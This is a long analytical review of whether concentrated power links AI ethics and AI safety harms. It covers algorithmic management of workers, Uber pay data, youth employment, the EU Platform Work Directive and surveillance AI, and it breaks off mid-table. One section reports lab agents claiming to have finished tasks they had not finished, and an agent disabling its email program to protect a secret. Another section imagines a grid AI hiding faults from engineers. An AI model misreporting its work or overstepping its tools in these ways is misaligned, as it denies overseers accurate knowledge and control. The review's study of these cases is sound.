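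The weak point is the inference that, because the companies could have prevented the harms, their power caused them. If a thousand small firms sold the same faulty software, each could also have prevented some harm by stopping, but none would have much power. The argument also treats unaccountable power and concentrated power as the same thing, though a tiny firm can answer to nobody and a state may regulate a monopoly tightly.

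### Weaker ways to connect the two fields

Earlier proposals for bringing the fields together did not depend on the harms having a common cause. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argues that each side has selfish reasons to pay attention to the other. Policies and research habits adopted now could affect what happens when AI is far more capable, and people working on today's problems could use the other side's forecasts.

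Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" caused some of the trouble because they mix up how advanced the AI is, when its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme. Hiring software is not advanced, but it could entrench inequality for generations, and a researcher who thinks only in terms of two camps may overlook this. The labels also lead people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, although Bostrom had not assumed in his argument that it was close.

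Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed the concept of an incompletely theorised agreement from constitutional law. People who can't settle a deep dispute agree on a practical measure, each for their own reasons, as governments did with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For example, one person may want to ban software that secretly manipulates people because it exploits them today, while another may want the same ban because a future ruler could use the software to stop a society's values from ever changing. Stix and Maas also suggest military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing risky research as areas for agreement.

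Stix and Maas admit that such agreements can be brittle. For example, both sides might support more caution about publishing research. If a company then announces that it will keep its best model secret, the decision may please people who fear misuse but appall those who fear the company. Stix and Maas also warn that an agreement on vague principles such as "responsible AI" would be the worst result, because it would hide the dispute without producing a policy.

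*AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), by Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, comes closer to a theory of power. They argue that purely technical safety research is inadequate because the dangers of an AI system depend on the society around it. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes the article's warning that unchecked advanced digital technologies serve "power and profit" at the expense of rights and democracy. According to Stanford HAI (2024), Lazar later told a workshop that the best hope of setting goals such as safety is to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power relations. On this view, power is only part of the explanation of AI's dangers.

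### What the co-authorship study measured

Members of the two fields rarely work together, which is odd if the fields have so much in common. In December 2025 Roytburg and Miller measured how rarely, starting with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 216 keywords and had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. By their keywords, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 mixed.

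They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. Of these links, 83.1 per cent stayed within a group. Chains of at most five links connected 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the field labels at random.

They also report that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors sat on 58 per cent of the shortest chains between the fields, and conclude that contact depends on a few brokers. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration arises because a few prolific people connect the whole network, and has little to do with safety and ethics. Just over half the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields, which makes the divide look less severe than the 83.1 per cent figure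 suggests.

Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that test a model's fairness and its resistance to misuse together. They want conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers jointly, with reviewers from both sides. They also want the fields to exchange methods. Auditors could use interpretability techniques to inspect what happens inside a model, and safety researchers could use participatory design to find out which values people want an AI system to follow. These proposals are sensible, but only participatory design gives outsiders any say, and none would show who controls a system.

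### Four claims about power

"Power explains these harms" can mean several things:

- Concentrated power causes the harms.
- Losing control is itself the harm, whatever happens afterwards.
- The same remedies work against discrimination, surveillance and takeover.
- The same measurements of control are useful to both fields.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. For example, a shared remedy would not prove a shared cause, since handwashing prevents many diseases that have different causes.

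The claims are easy to confuse because power can enter a chain of events at different points. Power is a cause when vendors of hiring software refuse to let anyone test whether it works. In an AI takeover, power is an intermediate step between the AI's wrong goal and the harm, and weakening the developers would not correct that goal. In a coup, one person's control over everyone else is the outcome, and the chain may have begun with a military rivalry that nobody meant to end in a coup. That outcome can then become a new cause, for instance when the ruler uses this control to abolish the courts.

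### Three test cases

Suppose a charity with six employees makes a free app that checks photographs of moles for skin cancer. The charity trained the app on public photographs, mostly of pale skin, and the app misses cancers on dark skin. Any clinic can stop using it at any time.

A hypothetical public electricity operator has an elected board, open meetings and legal protection for whistleblowers. It trains an AI system to run the grid and rewards the system for keeping grid faults low. The system learns to hide faults from the engineers.

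In the last case, hundreds of small groups around the world have AI that can help design a dangerous virus. Someone in one group makes and releases a virus, and millions of people die.

| Claim | Charity's cancer app | Public body's grid system | Virus design by many groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power causes the harm | No | No | No, the spread of the capability does |
| Losing control is the harm | Hardly | Largely | Only in part |
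| The same remedies work | Outside testing helps | Outside testing helps if the methods exist | Some remedies make it worse |
| The same measurements are useful | They would miss the error | Yes | Yes, but less concentration may mean more danger |

A defender of the unifying claim could say that power contributed to the charity's mistake. Perhaps there are few photographs of dark skin because hospitals and medical researchers neglected dark-skinned patients for decades. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the history of medicine. It is closer to Young's view of structural power than to the complaint that a few AI companies are too powerful, and breaking up those companies would not produce more photographs of dark skin.

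The patient's main loss is also not a loss of control. She could know the app's weaknesses, freely choose to use it, and still die of the cancer it missed. Being able to contest the result would help her less than it helps someone wrongly accused of fraud, because a person who is told her mole is harmless has no reason to appeal, so she needs someone to have tested the app on skin like hers.

The electricity operator's board has good reason to want a safe grid and would switch the system off if it knew about the faults. Good governance helps somewhat, since a board with no shareholders may test the system for longer and admit a problem sooner. But the board also needs a way to find out what the system is hiding, which more elections will not provide. "Losing control" describes the danger well, because the board still has the legal authority to run the grid but no longer has the information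 it needs to do so.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case that has already happened in a laboratory. Twenty researchers spent two weeks testing AI agents that had email accounts and could run commands on their own computers. Several agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. One agent was trying to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking whether the secret was gone. These look more like blunders than schemes. Still, having full administrative control over the agents did not ensure that their owners knew what the agents had done.

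The virus is the hardest case for the unifying claim. Defenders of the claim can say that the groups probably got their AI from a large company that released it without asking anyone, so the company's unchecked decision was part of the cause. But the groups might equally have trained the AI themselves, with no powerful actor involved. Preventing the disaster would require restricting who can use such AI, which would concentrate control over it. People dispute whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones, but the possibility is enough to show that dispersing power is not always a remedy.

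### What is left of the unifying claim

The claim that concentrated power causes all these harms fails in all three cases, but a weaker causal claim still holds. Unaccountable power makes many harms more likely and harder to correct, much as poverty raises the risk of many diseases without causing every case.

The idea that losing control is itself the harm fits coups, AI takeover and workers who lose their leverage, but it fits poorly with the missed cancer and the epidemic, where people die. Some remedies, including outside testing, duties to report accidents and protection for whistleblowers, are useful against quite different harms. These shared remedies are enough for the kind of agreement that Stix and Maas want, but not for a single programme of reform.

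Measurement may be the most promising common ground, as long as nobody treats a measure of control as a measure of safety. Engineers at the electricity operator and claimants at a welfare office would both benefit from knowing who can stop or change a system. But in the virus case, a researcher who counted only how many groups had the technology would have recorded steady progress until the day of the release.

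Lists of AI's risks generally treat power as one category among several. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, has separate categories for the centralisation of power, environmental harm and risks from AI systems interacting. It also describes dangerous capabilities separately, and says they could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or simple failure. *A survey of the potential long-term impacts of AI* likewise makes power one of five areas, alongside science, cooperation, values and epistemics (how people form beliefs).

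*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) unifies the fields in another way, by counting any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety work and judging it on its merits. This covers the cancer app, the grid and the virus, but it doesn't explain why the harms occur. The claim about power was interesting because it offered an explanation.

### Technical problems that remain whoever is in charge

Many safety researchers would say that the electricity operator's problem is the central one. Suppose a citizens' assembly took over every frontier developer. It would inherit models whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and it could not find out by voting whether a model's behavior was deceptive. The assembly could choose better goals than the companies did, but it would still need a reliable way to train a model to pursue them.

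The published research fits this objection. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the fields overlap most directly on value alignment, where a safety technique raises the question of whose values a model should learn. None of the 59 papers that tried to connect the fields dealt with robustness (whether a system keeps working under attack), while about a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field did. That may only show that nobody has tried to make the connection, but much of robustness research seems to be ordinary engineering that would be the same whoever owned the system.

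Yudkowsky also told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects that need different names. He guessed that some bias researchers want to broaden the word "safety" to kill efforts against extinction. Nelson replied that safety work had always covered a broad range of harms, and that the British government was the one changing the definition when it set up an institute to study only advanced AI. Albergotti sides with the sceptics of a broad definition, comparing it to asking a workplace safety inspector to handle discrimination and carbon emissions too.

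The comparison is a good argument for separate specialists but a weaker one against studying power, because the same employer may neglect both scaffolding and equal pay if nobody can make it stop. Institutions also decide whether anyone listens to the specialists. An engineer's discovery that a model hides faults is of little use unless she can delay the launch.

### Does talk of catastrophe help the companies?

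Other critics share Hao's worry that talk of catastrophe helps the companies and hides present harms. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks. When an interviewer asked him about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter".

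Their best evidence concerns the safety policies that frontier developers write for themselves. Most name certain dangers, typically weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control, and say what the company will do if a model becomes capable of them. Most don't do this for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do. The companies choose which harms oblige them to act. Safety researchers also have reason to object, because a company can change its own rule on bioweapons.

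Silva and Oduro also had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. But a paper that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning such harm, so work on preventing an AI-designed epidemic could fall outside the 11 per cent.

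Their figures give limited support to the idea that safety research displaced ethics research. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, and their share of all papers held steady, although it fell at the machine learning and language conferences. These counts can't show whether ethics research would have grown faster without the competition. Research on catastrophe is itself rare, as only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

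Warnings about extinction do not seem to distract the public from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in which 10,800 people read different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more in any case. This is good evidence about newspaper readers, but it does not address the complaint that such warnings divert research funding and ministers' time, which are more limited than people's capacity to worry.

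The critics may be right for a different reason. When *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people, extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the most effective. Supporters of a coalition against the companies had hoped that the urgency of extinction would win over the public, but a campaign that led with it could leave the companies facing less opposition than they otherwise would.

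### Disagreements that evidence can address

Some of this dispute is about values, and no experiment can settle whether people who are safe, rich and powerless have lost something that matters. Other parts depend on facts that researchers can check.

AI in today's workplaces is linked to gradual disempowerment only if it weakens workers' bargaining power. If it does, employees whose firms adopt AI should win fewer concessions afterwards than similar employees at firms that don't, even if their pay has not yet fallen. If they bargain as successfully as before, one of the main connections between the two fields is missing.

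The state links these harms to coups. Governments that buy surveillance software may gain new control, or they may already have been repressive and simply bought better tools. Telling these apart requires evidence from before and after the purchase, and some sign that rulers now depend less on their officials and soldiers.

Researchers studying concentration can find out how many actors own the most important chips and models, and how quickly others catch up. They can also test whether defences improve as fast as dangerous capabilities spread. The answers could differ by field. Wide access to translation software might be safe even if wide access to virus design tools is dangerous.

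Jedlička's prediction that people will resist in time can also be tested, at least partly. Unions, towns and AI companies' own staff have already opposed particular projects. Researchers can record which of them changed a decision and whether the change lasted. In Cerrillos, it lasted only in part.

All of these studies need a way to tell who controls what. One modest test would be to give two teams the same documents and interviews from a welfare office or AI company, and ask each team who could change a given decision and what they would lose by doing so. If the teams regularly disagreed, "power" would be too vague to connect the two fields.

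## Do workers lose bargaining power when AI manages or replaces them?

A taxi driver who takes orders from an app and a young accountant who can't find a first job may both blame AI, but it affects them differently. The driver's company still needs drivers, but it uses algorithmic management, which is software that assigns, monitors, evaluates, pays or disciplines workers. This weakens her position if the company knows much more than she does about what her work is worth, offers her a rate nobody else gets, or can dismiss her without anyone speaking to her. For the accountant, AI may do much of the work firms used to pay beginners to do. This can also hurt accountants who already have jobs, because an employer who could manage without them has less reason to agree to a raise.

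### How a worse alternative lowers pay

Suppose an insurance claims handler brings in £1,000 a week for her employer. She could earn £600 elsewhere, and the employer would earn nothing from her position if she left, so together they gain £400 a week from her staying. In a standard model of bargaining, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, two equally strong bargainers split that gain evenly. She is therefore paid £800, which is her £600 plus half the gain, and the employer keeps £200.

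Now suppose rival insurers automate their claims, and the best job she could find elsewhere pays £400. Her employer then buys software that could bring in £200 a week without her. Later, the software also helps her handle more claims.

| Situation | She brings in | She could earn elsewhere | Employer could earn without her | Her pay | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | £1,000 | £600 | £0 | £800 | 80% |
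| Rivals automate | £1,000 | £400 | £0 | £700 | 70% |
| Her employer could automate too | £1,000 | £400 | £200 | £600 | 60% |
| AI makes her more productive | £1,400 | £400 | £200 | £800 | 57% |

Her pay in each row is half of what she brings in, plus half of what she could earn elsewhere, minus half of what the employer could earn without her. So when what she could earn elsewhere falls by £1, her pay falls by 50p, even though she keeps the same job. In the last row her pay is back to £800, so wage statistics would show no loss. But she now gets a smaller share of what she brings in, and she would lose more income if she lost the job.

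Minimum wages, union agreements and fixed pay scales can stop pay from following these numbers. The even split also assumes that both sides know the figures. If the employer learned from software how little she would accept, and could make her a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it could pay her just over £400. The employer would also benefit from hiding how much she brings in, because she wouldn't know what to ask for.

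### What managers report

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six of them and published the results in 2025. It asked whether their firms used any of 15 tools, such as programs that set shifts or monitor the tone of phone calls. According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90 per cent of firms in the United States used at least one, compared with 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40 per cent in Japan.

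These figures count tools whether or not they use AI, including programs that only record working time, so they don't show that most people work under anything like Uber's app. Across all the countries, 14 per cent of firms used tools that punish poor performance and 23 per cent used tools that reward good work.

Sixty per cent of managers who used the tools thought their decisions had improved, partly because they had more information and more freedom to decide. But 28 per cent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 per cent couldn't follow the software's logic, which makes it hard for them to explain a decision and for workers to contest it.

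The survey can't show whether workers lost leverage, because it asked only managers. Their answers suggest that some workers still had it. In Japan and the four European countries, staff resistance was the second most common reason, after cost, that managers gave for not using such tools. In the United States, the second most common reason was a lack of skills.

### Uber's British drivers

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied pay directly, using records of 1.5 million trips that 258 British Uber drivers made between 2016 and 2024. The drivers obtained the records through their legal right to a copy of their personal data, with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers.

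Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, at first 20 per cent and later 25. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, which lets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. It stopped showing drivers the fares and barred them from asking passengers. One driver told researchers that drivers had agreed to the change "because we do not have any other option".

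After inflation, Uber drivers' average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. These figures cover all the time a driver was available for work, before deducting costs such as fuel and insurance. Uber prefers to exclude waiting time, and on that definition pay fell only from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits between jobs, which may have had more to do with an influx of new drivers than with the pricing formula. The influx also weakened the drivers' position, because extra drivers make each one easier to replace and cost Uber little when it doesn't pay for waiting time.

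Uber says that its average cut has stayed at about 25 per cent, and Binns and colleagues found the same average. But averaging the percentage taken from each trip can understate Uber's share of the total fares if Uber takes a larger percentage of expensive trips, as it did. For example, a driver who gets all of a £10 fare and half of a £40 fare has an average share of 75 per cent, but receives only £30 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 60 per cent. What Uber kept from each hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 in the period from 2020 to early 2022 to £11.70 in 2023 and 2024. The real increase may have been much smaller, because British prices rose by at least a fifth between the two periods, and Binns and colleagues mention adjusting hourly pay for inflation but not this figure.

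Dynamic pricing also affected drivers unequally. Of the 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change. Hours and experience didn't explain the difference, though the drivers who gained tended to accept slightly more of the jobs they were offered.

The American legal scholar Veena Dubal calls paying people different and changing rates for the same work "algorithmic wage discrimination". In a 2023 article based on years of research among Californian ride-hailing drivers, she argued that companies can use what they know about each driver's behaviour to set that driver's pay. The British results fit her account but don't prove it, because a formula that ignored who was driving could still favour people who work in certain places or at certain times. Either way,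 without a common rate, drivers will find it harder to compare their pay or make a joint demand.

Binns and colleagues also tested how much past experience could help a driver predict a trip's pay. A statistical model trained on 2022 trips failed completely to predict pay in 2023, but one trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay about as well as such models had in most earlier years. Drivers could probably learn the new system eventually, but for some time Uber knew how it set pay while drivers had to guess.

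The 258 drivers were volunteers, out of about 100,000 in the country, and those with grievances may have been more likely to sign up. Passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed while dynamic pricing was spreading, so the study can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing.

### Dismissal, injury and flexible hours

A company that can dismiss people automatically can easily threaten them. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million because its software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board that coordinates Europe's privacy regulators. Uber has stopped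 the practice and appealed against the fine.

Mistaken deactivations seem to be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Suspending dangerous drivers quickly is in passengers' interest, but the fear of suspension also affects drivers who have done nothing wrong. In research across a dozen countries, drivers said they accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings.

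Ordinary employees can lose out by having to work faster for the same pay. Amazon tracks how quickly its warehouse workers handle items. In December 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate committee reported that the company's warehouses had recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that an internal Amazon study had linked speed to injuries. Amazon disputes the report and says a later review found the internal study's method invalid. Comparing injury rates also can't separate the effect of monitoring from the effects of heavier work or more thorough record-keeping.

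Some workers gain from this software. In a 2019 study of American Uber drivers, Keith Chen, Judith Chevalier and colleagues estimated that drivers gained more than twice as much from the work as they would have under a less flexible arrangement. Some of the researchers had worked for Uber, but the finding is plausible, because a parent who can log off at school pick-up time may accept lower pay. Flexibility would help to explain why people drive for modest pay, but it wouldn't explain a fall in pay after dynamic pricing was introduced, because that change didn't make drivers' hours more flexible.

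Schedules can also become fairer. In an experiment at 28 Gap clothing shops in Chicago and San Francisco, Joan Williams, Susan Lambert and Saravanan Kesavan let staff at every shop swap shifts through an app. Managers at some randomly chosen shops also gave staff steadier hours, and median sales there rose by 7 per cent compared with the others. Managers could instead use similar software to send people home whenever trade is slow. As with Kasy and Abebe's hiring algorithm, the effect on workers depends largely on who chooses the software's objective.

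### Fewer first jobs

The best-known evidence on replacement comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. The paper ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest.

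Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Employers hired fewer young people but didn't let more of their existing young workers go. Young people's employment also fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, and didn't fall in the same way where people mostly use AI to help them work.

None of this proves that AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which began rising in 2022. The researchers answer that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the result almost unchanged. Adjusting for education changes it more. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but the fall is only 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation.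 The smaller figure is the better estimate if the pandemic harmed graduates' prospects independently of AI. But if AI is replacing what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

Another reason for doubt is that a large government survey shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll data but 2 in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. ADP's clients in the sample tend to be large firms, with a larger share of exposed jobs than usual.

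Other studies have produced mixed results. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, says other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United States and the United Kingdom. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job postings, found a considerably weaker link with AI after adjusting for remote work. The same adjustment makes little difference in the ADP data. A general slowdown in hiring could also explain some of what people attribute to AI. Employers in the ADP data have hired less since 2022 at every age and level of exposure to AI, which may hurt young people most because they are looking for a first job.

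### Pay, quits and labour's share

Job counts don't measure bargaining power. A firm that hires fewer beginners may have more need of its experienced staff, who could then win higher pay. In the bargaining example, the claims handler keeps her job in every row.

So far, base pay has changed little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear relationship between AI exposure and the starting pay of young recruits. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. This might be an early sign of weaker bargaining power, but the difference is small. The data leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which can be a large part of pay in exposed jobs such as software engineering. Employers also rarely cut salaries, so weaker bargaining power could take years to affect pay.

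Quits could reveal a change sooner, because people usually resign when they have somewhere better to go. In the ADP data, the rate at which people leave their jobs has fallen since 2022 at every age and level of exposure to AI. If fewer people are resigning because they can't find a better offer, they have less bargaining power. But the rate combines resignations with dismissals, so it could also have fallen because employers are dismissing fewer people. It fell even in the least exposed jobs, which suggests that AI isn't the only cause.

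Labour's share of income comes closest to the last column of the table. In the United States it has drifted down since about 2000, long before ChatGPT, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions, dominant firms and older kinds of automation, so a further fall in the national figure wouldn't show how much AI contributed. Researchers could instead compare the ratio of pay to output per worker at firms that adopt AI and at similar firms that don't. That would also be difficult, because firms that adopt AI early may already differ from the rest, and workers at a firm without AI can still lose bargaining power if its competitors automate.

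### The Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the European Union work through platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo. The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write new rights for these people into national law.

If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, courts must presume that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. This could matter a great deal to couriers in France, where most delivery platforms treat them as self-employed. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the minimum wage.

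Other rules apply whether or not the worker is an employee:

- A platform must tell workers what its software monitors, which main factors affect decisions such as pay, and how much each factor counts.
- It may not process data on their emotional state or private conversations, or use data to predict whether they will join a union or take collective action.
- A human being must make any decision to suspend or remove someone, and the platform must give written reasons.
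- A worker can have her ratings and reviews sent to another company.

The last rule addresses the same problem as the bargaining example. An Uber driver with five years of good ratings may have to start again without them if she joins a competitor. If the competitor counts those ratings, leaving becomes a better option for her, and Uber has more reason to keep her.

The directive gives workers information and grounds for objecting, but the platform still chooses its pay formula. A driver could learn that demand and location affect her pay and still have no way to make the company pay more. Platforms must give the people who oversee these systems the authority to override them, and the directive protects those people from dismissal for doing so, but the human who signs off a worker's dismissal could still approve whatever the software recommends. The rules cover only platforms, so they don't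 apply to a warehouse or an insurer that manages its own staff with similar software.

The directive may also be weak on subcontracting. It requires equal protection for people who work through an intermediary, but Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) argue in *Employees without Employers* that subcontracting itself is the structural problem in German food delivery. Germany's upper house has suggested requiring platforms to employ their workers directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher support such a ban on subcontracted labour.

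Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline for implementing the directive, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli wrote on 1 December that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. Unions expect some governments to weaken existing protections, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026).

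The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late in writing a directive into national law, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers. But a courier generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until her country has passed its own law, so it is too early to tell whether these rights change anyone's pay or job security. Researchers may eventually be able to study this by comparing platform workers in countries that acted early with those in countries that acted late.

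### If AI could do most work

Everyone in these studies works, or is looking for work, in an economy that still needs people. Uber manages its drivers closely because it can't yet replace them all. Its success in keeping more of each expensive fare is evidence of how a company uses an information advantage, but it is little evidence of what will happen once cars drive themselves.

The bargaining example suggests why projecting today's trends forward would be risky. Suppose the claims handler still brings in £1,000 and could earn £400 elsewhere, while the software that could replace her keeps improving. As the employer's earnings without her rise from nothing to £600, her pay falls steadily from £700 to £400. Beyond that point no wage suits both sides, and she loses the job. Someone who had watched her pay fall slowly for ten years would have had little warning that she would lose the job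 altogether.

She could then take the £400 job only if it still existed. The young Americans in the ADP study faced a shrinking market for work exposed to AI, while employment in less exposed occupations was growing. If AI could do most jobs more cheaply, people would have few such occupations to move into, and their alternative might be a state benefit. Comparing exposed and unexposed workers cannot show what happens when almost everyone is exposed.

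Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no forecast, but they point out that people kept their jobs and real wages rose through earlier waves of new technology. They also found that employment of workers over 40 grew faster in occupations where people use AI mainly for help. If AI continues to make experienced workers more useful, those workers could keep a good deal of bargaining power for a long time.

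Stable pay today doesn't show whether workers are losing bargaining power, because wages rise before they collapse in the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use to illustrate gradual disempowerment. Since the theory is compatible with both rising and falling wages, it needs another test. A good one would be the share of output that workers receive at firms that adopt AI. If that share held steady while AI took over more and more tasks, it would be evidence against the claim that AI is already eroding workers' leverage.

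## Do surveillance and military AI move control toward the state?

Rulers depend on police officers, intelligence analysts and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or about one for every 180 people, and well over 150,000 informers. Software that recognises faces or summarises phone calls can do some of their work for much less money. A government that buys it can afford to look for more opponents and needs fewer officials, who might warn them.

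Armies are already doing some work with far fewer people. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 soldiers using Maven, the US military's software for finding targets, had roughly matched a targeting team of about 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is loose because the newer team worked in exercises. But an officer who doubts that a target is lawful has many more colleagues to consult in a team of 2,000 than in a team of 20, and many more people could leak to the press.

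A state can identify its opponents and still fail to control them. The Stasi had files on millions of people, yet on 9 October 1989 about 70,000 marched through Leipzig and the security forces let them pass. In June 2025 Hungary's government banned the Budapest Pride march and allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify anyone who went. Well over 100,000 people marched, and the police later said they would not fine them. Surveillance probably helps a ruler most early on, when a protest movement is still only a few dozen organisers.

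### From research papers to surveillance patents

Five years after asking how AI shifts power, Kalluri published a study in *Nature* with Birhane and colleagues about where surveillance technology comes from. They traced the patents that cited papers from a long-running conference on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. The study covered more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people, Nature Asia reports. Some papers called the people in their images "objects", which made their purpose harder to see.

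The number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. An earlier version of the study, by Kalluri and colleagues (2023), found that of the institutions whose papers had led to patents, 74 per cent had most of those papers used in surveillance patents. Leading universities and big technology companies were prominent among them.

The study is good evidence that the field supplies surveillance technology, but weaker evidence that anyone gained control. Many patents never become products. Extracting data about people can also be harmless, as when a driverless car detects people to avoid hitting them. The fivefold rise also partly reflects the growth of the conference, which published far more papers in the 2010s than in the 1990s.

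### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines unrest in China before and after local police bought facial recognition software. According to TerraDaily, the study matched 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. After unrest in an area, local police bought more facial recognition software, and unrest there then fell.

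The fall in unrest might have happened anyway, because protests usually die down. To account for this, Beraja and colleagues used fine weather as a cause of unrest unrelated to the police budget, since people protest more on dry days. Fine weather produced less additional unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. This makes it more likely that the software, or something the police bought along with it, was suppressing protest.

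The companies that won these contracts also benefited, going on to develop more software, including products for commercial customers. A government that fears protest may therefore end up with a stronger AI industry, which can sell it better tools for preventing protest. This is a case of political power turning into economic power and back, as Mann described.

The study has limits. The unrest data come from news reports, and a government that controls the press can keep unrest out of the news without preventing it. China also had a large police force and little tolerance of protest long before it had facial recognition.

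*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, and especially likely to import it from China after unrest at home. These imports coincided with a broader decline in the quality of the countries' institutions. But a government that is already dismantling its courts may buy surveillance AI as part of the same effort, so the timing doesn't show that the technology caused the decline.

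### When more accurate software means more control

In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched his old driving licence photograph with a blurry security image, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after such matches. Most of them, like Williams, were Black. Nobody knows the true number, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the software.

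Unequal error rates are plausibly part of the cause. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition algorithms. Many of them wrongly matched photos of different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The gap was much smaller in the best algorithms, so better software can reduce this kind of discrimination.

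It can also make the police more powerful. Suppose they scan a demonstration for 100 organisers on a watchlist, and 40,000 white people and 10,000 Black people who are not on the list also attend.

| | Old software | New software |
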